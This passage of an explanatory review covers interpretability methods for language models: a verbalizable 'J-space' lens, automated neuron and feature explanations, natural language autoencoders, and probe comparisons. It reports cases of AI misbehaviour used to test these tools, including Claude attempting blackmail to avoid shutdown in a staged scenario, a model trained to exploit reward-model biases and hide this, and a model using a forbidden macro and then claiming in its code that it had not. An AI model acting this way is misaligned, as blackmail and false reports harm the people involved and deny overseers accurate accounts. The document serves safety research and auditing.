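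Even with the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging whether sentences were grammatical, classifying sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero, and it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarisation, analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then store intermediate results in the text.

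The model also became much worse at recalling trivia, so the pattern isn't a simple division between easy and hard tasks. The researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

The presence of a word in the lens doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand. In one experiment, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model was continuing a Spanish passage or answering questions about it. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

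A model can also use information without that information appearing in the lens. Sonnet 4.5 tracked line length well enough to break lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked it for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. Someone who inspected only the first task might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't tracking length.

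### Reading signs of deception

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 normal runs, but in 13 of 180 (7%) after the researchers removed directions for words about tests and fiction. Representing the scenario as staged therefore seems to have been one reason the model didn't attempt blackmail. It wasn't the only reason, because the model still made no attempt in most of the altered runs.

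The lens also showed signs of a goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. That model tried to exploit known biases in the system used to score its answers, and hid this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated questions, such as a simple multiplication problem, but never for a comparison model without the hidden goal. The logit lens showed neither word. However, the researchers using the lens knew what to look for, as with other planted flaws.

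In another experiment, they trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty when someone interrupted it during a task. It then became more honest in a test without interruptions, where it had to report on work that included a made-up software bug. Its dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22 but had no effect on the model before this training. The lens had therefore found directions responsible for most of the improvement on this test. On a second honesty test, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

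An empty reading doesn't prove that a model is safe. The lens finds concepts that a single token can name, so it may miss a plan that is hard to put into one word. Its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the model and sometimes make no sense in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough.

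### Outside commentary and replication

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory. It holds that the brain does most of its work in separate specialised systems, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a workspace that all those systems can use. Dehaene and Naccache called the discovery of a similar structure in a language model a "landmark in consciousness research" and an important step for interpretability.

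Dehaene and Naccache also had doubts about the comparison with people, in whom information seems to enter the workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues hadn't shown this in Claude in their first draft. They then blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions, and found that early layers reflected the mixture while later ones mostly represented one country. Dehaene and Naccache accepted this as partial support, but still titled their objection "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated". They also thought 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. Later tests suggested that many of these concepts belong to the same idea, and that only about six unrelated items fit at once.

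Dehaene and Naccache also point out that people often give sincere but false explanations of their own behaviour, and they suspect that the J-space has a similar limitation. They cite earlier work by Anthropic in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. A method that looks for what a model can put into words could miss the steps that the model leaves out of its own explanations.

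Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two other researchers on AI consciousness also contributed a commentary. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed another, which includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. Anthropic has released its code, so others can try the lens on such models, but people outside the company can't repeat the experiments on Claude. Gurnee and colleagues studied mostly large models and don't know how the J-space changes with size, or whether small models have one.

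## Using language models to explain other models

In February 2023, Casper argued that mechanistic interpretability might never scale unless researchers automated the process of forming hypotheses about what a part of a network does. Three months later, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to do this. Other teams have since used language models to describe sparse features and, later, whole activations, including those of Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model of early 2026.

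### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and test an explanation of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 some passages with the neuron's activation on each token and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. They then gave GPT-4 only the explanation and some text, had it predict the activation on each token, and compared the predictions with the real activations. Bau Lab's class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, call the model under study the subject, the one that writes explanations the explainer, and the one that predicts activations the simulator.

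The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$, where $t$ runs over the tokens and a bar marks an average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means that there is no such relation. In an invented example, a neuron's activations on the four words "born in May 1959" are 0, 0, 4 and 8. Given the explanation "years", the simulator might guess 0, 0, 0 and 8. The real activations average 3 and the guesses average 2, so the score is 40/√(44 × 48), or 0.87. The explanation "dates" might produce guesses of 0, 0, 4 and 8, which score 1. "Prepositions" might produce 0, 8, 0 and 0, which score −0.52.

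OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons (at least 0.3%) had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, but most of these neurons were "not very interesting". The method also did worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. That decline was a bad sign for using the method on frontier models.

Even an explanation with a perfect score would cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does to the rest of the model. A neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" would score equally well in either case.

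### What OpenAI expected next

OpenAI found it promising that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development", and wrote that "we will find better explanations" as models become more intelligent and more helpful as assistants. It had some evidence for this, since average scores rose with the capability of the model writing the explanations. Scores also rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did.

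The forecast that machine-written explanations would improve as models improved is fairly weak, and is easily mistaken for a much stronger one, that AI would eventually explain a whole frontier model well enough for people to rely on the result. OpenAI hoped for something similar to the stronger version. It wanted to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after release, and to have models form and test hypotheses as a researcher would. But it presented these as goals, and said there was a long way to go "before these techniques can surface behaviors like dishonesty". In a forum thread called *New OpenAI Paper*, one reader found it reassuring that OpenAI had chosen such a project, but did not "particularly expect much of this approach at the object-level".

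### High scores and wrong explanations

Even the best explanations did badly in a stricter test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. (They counted 1,700 of these, 0.6% of the total, so OpenAI's "over 1,000" may have been a cautious figure.) For each one, they had another model write sentences containing words the explanation covered, and they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron.

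On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the words its explanation covered, and the explanation covered only 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group of 300, explanations with higher scores from GPT-4 weren't more accurate.

The scores were misleading because of how OpenAI chose the test passages. Each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five picked at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that explanation is wrong, but the mistake affects the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance is about 0.5%. But OpenAI had claimed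 only that a score of 0.8 meant the explanation accounted for most of a neuron's behaviour on the text that activated it most strongly.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations picked out neurons that the model uses. For example, they ran GPT-2 on "The year after 2023 is" while giving some of its neurons the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer "2001". Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random, except on tasks about numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept did far better on every task. So the neurons did contain the relevant information, but the explanations were little help in finding it.

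Huang and colleagues also objected to writing explanations in ordinary language. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "pizza and related food items" could cover only pizza ingredients or all Italian food, and prompting the explainer model to clarify would not produce a dependable answer. They suggested using a programming language instead, which would be precise but much harder for most people to read.

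### Labels for millions of features

Neurons were also hard to explain, because a short label can't accurately describe a neuron with several unrelated meanings. Sparse features were expected to have fewer meanings each, but the autoencoders in Gemma Scope have tens of millions of features, and a similar set for the largest open models could have hundreds of millions or more.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built free software to label features on that scale. Simulating an activation for every token takes a lot of computing power, so they devised tests that need less. In one, called detection, a language model is given an explanation and five passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. For a feature explained as "the tight end position in American football", it should pick a passage about the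 tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about *The Lord of the Rings*. In a second test, called fuzzing, the model judges whether highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature. Across 600 sets of scores, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.70 with OpenAI's simulation method, while detection's was only 0.44. The tests apparently measure somewhat different things, and researchers have no agreed definition of a good explanation.

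The choice of examples also affects the quality of explanations. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only a feature's strongest activations, the explanations were specific but often wrong about weaker ones. When they drew examples from the whole range, the explanations held up better on weaker activations but could become too broad to be useful, as with a label that begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts".

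Features scored much higher than neurons in these tests, and neurons did only slightly better than the features of an autoencoder with random weights. This is a good reason to prefer features, at least if the aim is a label that fits. Some features had no simple label based on their inputs but did have one based on their effects. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words related to reputation. A method based only on what activates a feature would have missed this. OpenAI had warned of the same problem with neurons.

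Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), at the AI research organisation Transluce, returned to neurons in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, by having a language model write 25 candidate descriptions of each neuron and keeping the one that scored best. One neuron, which is active on word fragments such as "LAB" and "CAB", shows why it helps to generate several candidates. Four of its five sampled descriptions scored below 0.3, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The fifth listed the fragments and scored 0.86.

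On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those written by a human expert, one of the researchers. Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on similar machine-written descriptions, which could have favoured the automatic ones. With a simulator that had no such training, both scores were lower, but the automatic descriptions still scored slightly higher, 0.38 to 0.34. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

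Choi and colleagues chose neurons partly because they come with the model, whereas features require researchers to train an autoencoder first. They found the descriptions useful for tracing a model's mistakes. But they scored each description on 20 passages with very strong activations and only 5 random ones, so the problem Huang and colleagues identified could affect these scores too. Some neurons with Bible-related descriptions were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

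### From single units to whole activations

Even if every feature had a perfect label, someone would still have to combine the labels to get an idea of what the model is representing. Hundreds of features can be active on a single token, and a concept missing from the feature dictionary can't show up. Researchers can avoid both problems by having a language model describe the whole activation vector in ordinary text, but the describing model can write anything, including false statements.

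One way to train such a model is to have it answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues call this kind of model an activation oracle. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know some answers. For example, they might instruct an assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, record an activation from later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer a question about what the assistant will discuss. They hope the oracle will also answer correctly when nobody knows the answer.

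Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found them hard to trust. Rewording a question changed scores by as much as 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Questions also give the oracle hints. If someone asks whether the model has identified the user as Russian, the oracle can guess that the answer is yes. Someone who doesn't already suspect this wouldn't think to ask.

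### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Chalnev independently developed a similar one. An NLA consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The activation reconstructor estimates the original vector from those paragraphs alone. It uses the copied model's layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a simple learned conversion.

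Training reduces the average squared error of the rebuilt vector:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\mathbf{h})}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is a description that the verbalizer AV writes for it, and AR is the reconstructor. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the verbalizer writes two descriptions, from which the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.8, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first one. The reconstructor also learns to produce vectors closer to the original activation from the descriptions it receives.

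This formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text did turn into gibberish while the reconstructions got better. The researchers therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of passages of text, then trained the verbalizer to write these guesses and the reconstructor to read them. During later training, they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

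The summaries alone gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3–0.4, and the later training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The researchers tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seemed to be in the meaning of the text.

They also tested whether the descriptions became more informative, using five tasks where they knew some of what the activation should contain. Results improved for the NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes by very little, as when the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86% on one classification task. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tasks. This suggests that a higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean a better description, although differences between the models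 make the comparison uncertain.

### What NLAs found in Claude

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, Claude replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before that word. Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is a convincing success because the researchers could confirm the NLA's suggestion without relying on the NLA.

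In another test, the researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had probably not planned to deceive anyone. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro against instructions and added a line to its code stating that it had not. In that case, the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

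The best-known results concern whether Claude represents a situation as a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that NLAs showed signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the rate was 16%, although Claude never said it was being tested.

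These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. A false alarm rate of 0.6% per description would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts, so the comparison with real conversations is much more informative than the 26% alone. That comparison is also imperfect, because the verbalizer is itself a version of Claude and might recognise a famous benchmark from details in the activation even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make inferences of this kind.

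They have some evidence against that explanation. When they pushed Claude's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, the number of flagged transcripts rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they tried. But the NLA missed many cases in the blackmail scenario, where it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude openly wrote that it might be in a test. Even on the tokens right next to such a statement, the NLA's descriptions didn't mention being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes something.

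NLAs also helped in an auditing game, in which an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

There are also reasons not to read too much into the difference. The researchers had changed the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already held indirect information about the planted motive, and its output may have drawn on that as well as on the activations. This may not matter in a real audit, which could also start from a copy of the suspect model. The output of an NLA at a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but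 not the motive behind them, so an auditor who had chosen that layer would probably have missed the motive.

### Invented details and other limits

NLAs often invent things. One NLA, given a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, quotes Anthropic's figures for the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA: 64% for claims about a passage's theme, 28% for claims about people or things in it, and 24% for details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

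A claim about what Claude was representing can't be checked against the passage the way an invented quotation can. Anthropic therefore advises looking for themes rather than trusting single statements, and confirming important findings in other ways. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often true, which helps a little. Lipton's 2016 warning that explanations can be plausible but false also applies here.

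Changing the model through an NLA is also unreliable. The change from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the rhyming couplet worked about half the time, and some results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In another experiment, the researchers used a system prompt that offered Claude a reward for even numbers, and Claude gave them even when the user asked for odd ones. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, Claude gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme that the descriptions capture something Claude uses, because the edit didn't mention the answer it was meant to produce. But Claude's original behaviour depended on tiny details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment on the public version of Claude.

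The computation NLAs require is another obstacle. The main stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B, an open model much smaller than the largest ones, took a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips. An NLA then writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider longer conversations impractical, and they can't use NLAs to monitor a model continuously while it trains. A probe could run continuously because it needs only one weighted sum per activation.

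### Outside tests

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines how much the descriptions depend on the guesses Claude supplied at the start. Its experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model. In one, Claude worked a love of Carthage into all its guesses. After 200 rounds of training, this remained in only 0.6% of descriptions, presumably because praise for Carthage takes up space and doesn't help to rebuild an activation.

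In a second, more damaging experiment, Claude was told to write false guesses. After training, only 0.7% of the claims about the text from the NLA that began with these guesses were true, but its FVE was 0.68, almost the same as a normal NLA's 0.70. Training raised the normal NLA's FVE but lowered its share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%.

One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly, even when it made up everything else. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that token, reached an FVE of 0.67. So a good reconstruction may depend on a few correct words, even if the rest is nonsense. This is strong evidence that FVE can't show whether a description is true, but much weaker evidence about the Opus 4.6 NLA, which made far fewer false claims.

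*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about tests on the larger open model Qwen 3.6-27B, found that the text did not support about 90% of the specific names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions. Yet replacing these details with others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the themes lowered it by only 0.07. If the text says "Mike is alive" and the verbalizer writes "James is alive", the reconstructor may have learned to get useful information from the wrong name. That would be a mild version of the private code that Anthropic tried to rule out. Anthropic's tests could easily have missed it, because a paraphrase or a French translation normally keeps the names.

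As a remedy, the post also proposes rewarding the verbalizer for mentioning names and numbers that do appear in the text. Over 800 further rounds of training, the share of mentioned names and numbers that appeared in the text rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE stayed at about 0.42. This is encouraging, since the verbalizer never sees the text and has to recover these details from the activation. But the new reward only checks details against the text, so it can't verify claims that the model suspects a test or intends to mislead a grader, which are the claims an auditor most needs to trust. The post covers a single model and had not been peer reviewed.

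### How the 2023 forecast has fared

OpenAI's weak forecast has largely come true. Choi and colleagues report that the 2023 explanations scored 0.151 on average. Their own 2024 descriptions scored about four times as high, although they used a different model, text and simulator. GPT-4 was worse than people at writing explanations in 2023, but by the end of 2024 language models were about as good or slightly better.

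OpenAI was only partly right about the reason for the progress, much of which didn't come from more intelligent explainers. Choi and colleagues gained a lot by choosing among many candidate descriptions and training a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on the best ones. That model wrote better descriptions than its teacher model. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations were only about as good as those of a weaker open model, Llama 3.1 70B, though they had designed their prompts for Llama. Explaining features instead of neurons also raised scores.

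NLAs fit OpenAI's reasoning better. The verbalizer begins as a copy of the model it describes, so a more capable model has a more capable verbalizer. The 2023 method worked poorly on larger models, but the NLA for Opus 4.6 showed no such decline on most tests.

The strong forecast, that AI would explain a frontier model well enough for people to rely on the explanation, has not come true so far. NLAs do run on frontier models and have helped researchers find real faults, which suggests they are somewhat useful. But an NLA describes only one layer at one token at a time, most of its specific claims are false, and it can miss suspicions that the model has put in writing. Nobody knows how many hidden problems it would miss in a model without a planted flaw. OpenAI gave no date for its larger goals, so these failures don't rule them out. Its caution about dishonesty was reasonable in 2023 but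 now needs some qualification, because in the forbidden macro case an NLA produced signs of an attempt to mislead by a frontier model that nobody had deliberately trained to deceive.

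## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

In 2025, several teams compared sparse features with simple alternatives on tasks that matter for their own sake, such as detecting dangerous requests. The alternatives usually performed better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed what it works on partly because of these results.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. They had spent much of the previous year on sparse autoencoders and chose a task on which they expected the autoencoders' features to do well. A plain probe can use every number in an activation vector, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training examples. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar requests, because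 it has less opportunity to learn such patterns.

They used Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model. They trained the probes on 4,046 requests, then tested them on 1,014 similar ones and on 3,850 from other sources that used other disguises. Some harmful requests looked innocent, and some innocent ones looked harmful.

They scored each probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

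The plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature couldn't properly separate even the training requests. Probes that combined several features did almost perfectly on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

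The problem arose partly because the autoencoder lost relevant information. When the researchers trained a plain probe on rebuilt activations instead of the original ones, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

This was a single task, and the plain probe did so well on it that sparse features could hardly have done better. Plain probes again beat sparse features when Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to detect deceptive behaviour.

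### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, or whether one statement follows logically from another. They also used Gemma 2 9B, and repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the yes and no examples, and fitted a weighted sum of those features to predict the answer. They compared this method with five standard ways of training a classifier on the raw activations, including a plain probe.

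When someone tries many methods and reports the best test score, that score is often due to luck. To avoid this, the researchers used separate validation examples to choose a method for each dataset, then measured its test score. They did this once with the standard methods alone and once with the feature probes added. The difference in test scores shows what a practitioner would gain from having sparse features available.

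With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected a feature probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers weren't surprised, since ordinary probes already work well in such conditions. They then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Condition | What changed | Result for sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No average gain |
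| Unbalanced groups | One group as small as 5% of the examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels corrupted | No average gain over a plain probe |
| Shifted test data | Altered test examples on 8 datasets, some of them translations | Often worse than a plain probe |

One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature detected it with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because the feature didn't activate on the French phrase. Nothing in the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", indicated that it would miss the French phrase.

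Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for sparse features in detecting misuse related to biology. They had used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted the Anthropic method, feature probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when they then let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to use, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

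Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and the one on harmful requests, so the studies aren't fully independent. But both had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, so they probably weren't hoping for this result. A fairer criticism is that all the main experiments used the layer where the standard methods did best, and some concepts might have had a cleaner feature at another layer.

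### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a mostly separate group at Stanford, tested steering as well as detection. It used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for sparse features, so every concept supposedly had a matching feature. Language models wrote 144 training examples for each concept.

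To measure steering, they had a language model rate each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall rating was the harmonic mean:

$$\text{rating} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall rating of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall rating zero. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

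| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Plain probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
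| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. It is about the simplest direction to compute, yet it beat sparse features at both tasks. Even a classifier that only counted words was far better at detection than features chosen by their labels, though machine-written examples probably contain words that give the concept away.

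When the researchers used labelled examples to choose features, most of the features' deficit in detection disappeared. The deficit was therefore probably due more to the labels on Neuronpedia than to the features themselves. However, choosing features this way didn't improve steering.

The plain probe was among the worst methods at steering, even though it was among the best at detecting concepts. A probe learns the weights that best separate activations with the concept from those without it, and these weights can differ from the change the concept makes to the activations. For example, suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two numbers, while unrelated noise adds the same random amount to both. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise, so a good probe learns the weights (1, −1). But steering by adding (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which the concept doesn't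 affect. With enough examples, the difference in means approaches (1, 0), the concept's actual effect.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came fairly close to LoRA at steering, so these results count more against sparse autoencoders than against working with a model's internals in general. Potts, who worked on AxBench, wrote later in 2025 that the number of success stories in interpretability was "rising fast".

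### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench evaluated sparse features unfairly. They matched features to tags that users had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a sports forum. The best matches were features that were often active in posts with the tag and rarely active in posts without it. They kept at most the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each match. On several forums, these features steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

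That comparison with LoRA is unreliable because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where it was tested on different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, which suggests that the tags were easier, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

Other parts of the study are more convincing. The selected features almost matched prompting at getting the concept to appear in the response. They also steered better than random features when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. These results are good evidence that some features affect the model as their labels suggest, but weaker evidence that anyone should use them to control a model. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call this kind of steering "controlled damage", and that damage makes it less useful in a product.

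### Why a plain probe can win

Researchers train a probe on the property they want to detect, whereas they train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct activations. A property can be important to people but contribute very little to the activations.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the topic. The second is 0.1 for harmful requests and −0.1 for harmless ones, and all four combinations are equally likely. An autoencoder that ignores the second number still explains more than 99.9% of the variance, but its features contain no information about harm. A probe trained on labelled requests can learn to classify every request correctly from the second number alone.

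Smith and colleagues weren't sure which of three explanations applied to their result. The autoencoder might have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. Its features might also have represented accidental patterns just as well as real signs of harm, in which case using only a few features would not protect against relying on those patterns. Or "harmful intent" might be a loose mixture of many concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would need many features to represent it.

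If the last explanation is right, a model could use the sparse features and they could still perform worse than a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise accept that a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage in their tests. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that current sparse features aren't very useful for detecting known properties, but they can't show whether the model uses those features.

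### Finding what nobody was looking for

Sparse features did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. While building their detector, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a detector could have scored well by using punctuation. They corrected the data before the final comparison. The plain probe also benefited from this correction, so its near-perfect score understates what the features contributed.

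Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of text written by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's passages more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

Another feature exposed errors in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It was active on many sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labeled grammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. On mislabeled sentences, the feature did considerably better than a plain probe, probably because the probe was trained on the faulty labels and the autoencoder was not.

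However, Kantamneni and colleagues later found that a plain probe could have led them to the same problems. When they ran their probe for machine-written text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. By then, though, they already knew what they would find, and sparse features had made the discovery easier. A probe also gives only one combined score, so it could hide the second or third most important pattern.

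Some studies found that sparse features had an advantage on narrower tasks. Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and this worked better than other methods when labelled data was scarce. Nguyen and colleagues found that features seemed better for detecting personal information, but not in English-only data. Features also helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Nobody had trained a probe to detect this beforehand.

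### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

After their result on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues said their team would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They predicted that methods based on sparse autoencoders were unlikely to be a game-changer "any time soon" and plausibly never would be. They still expected the methods to have some uses, and thought researchers should keep them available.

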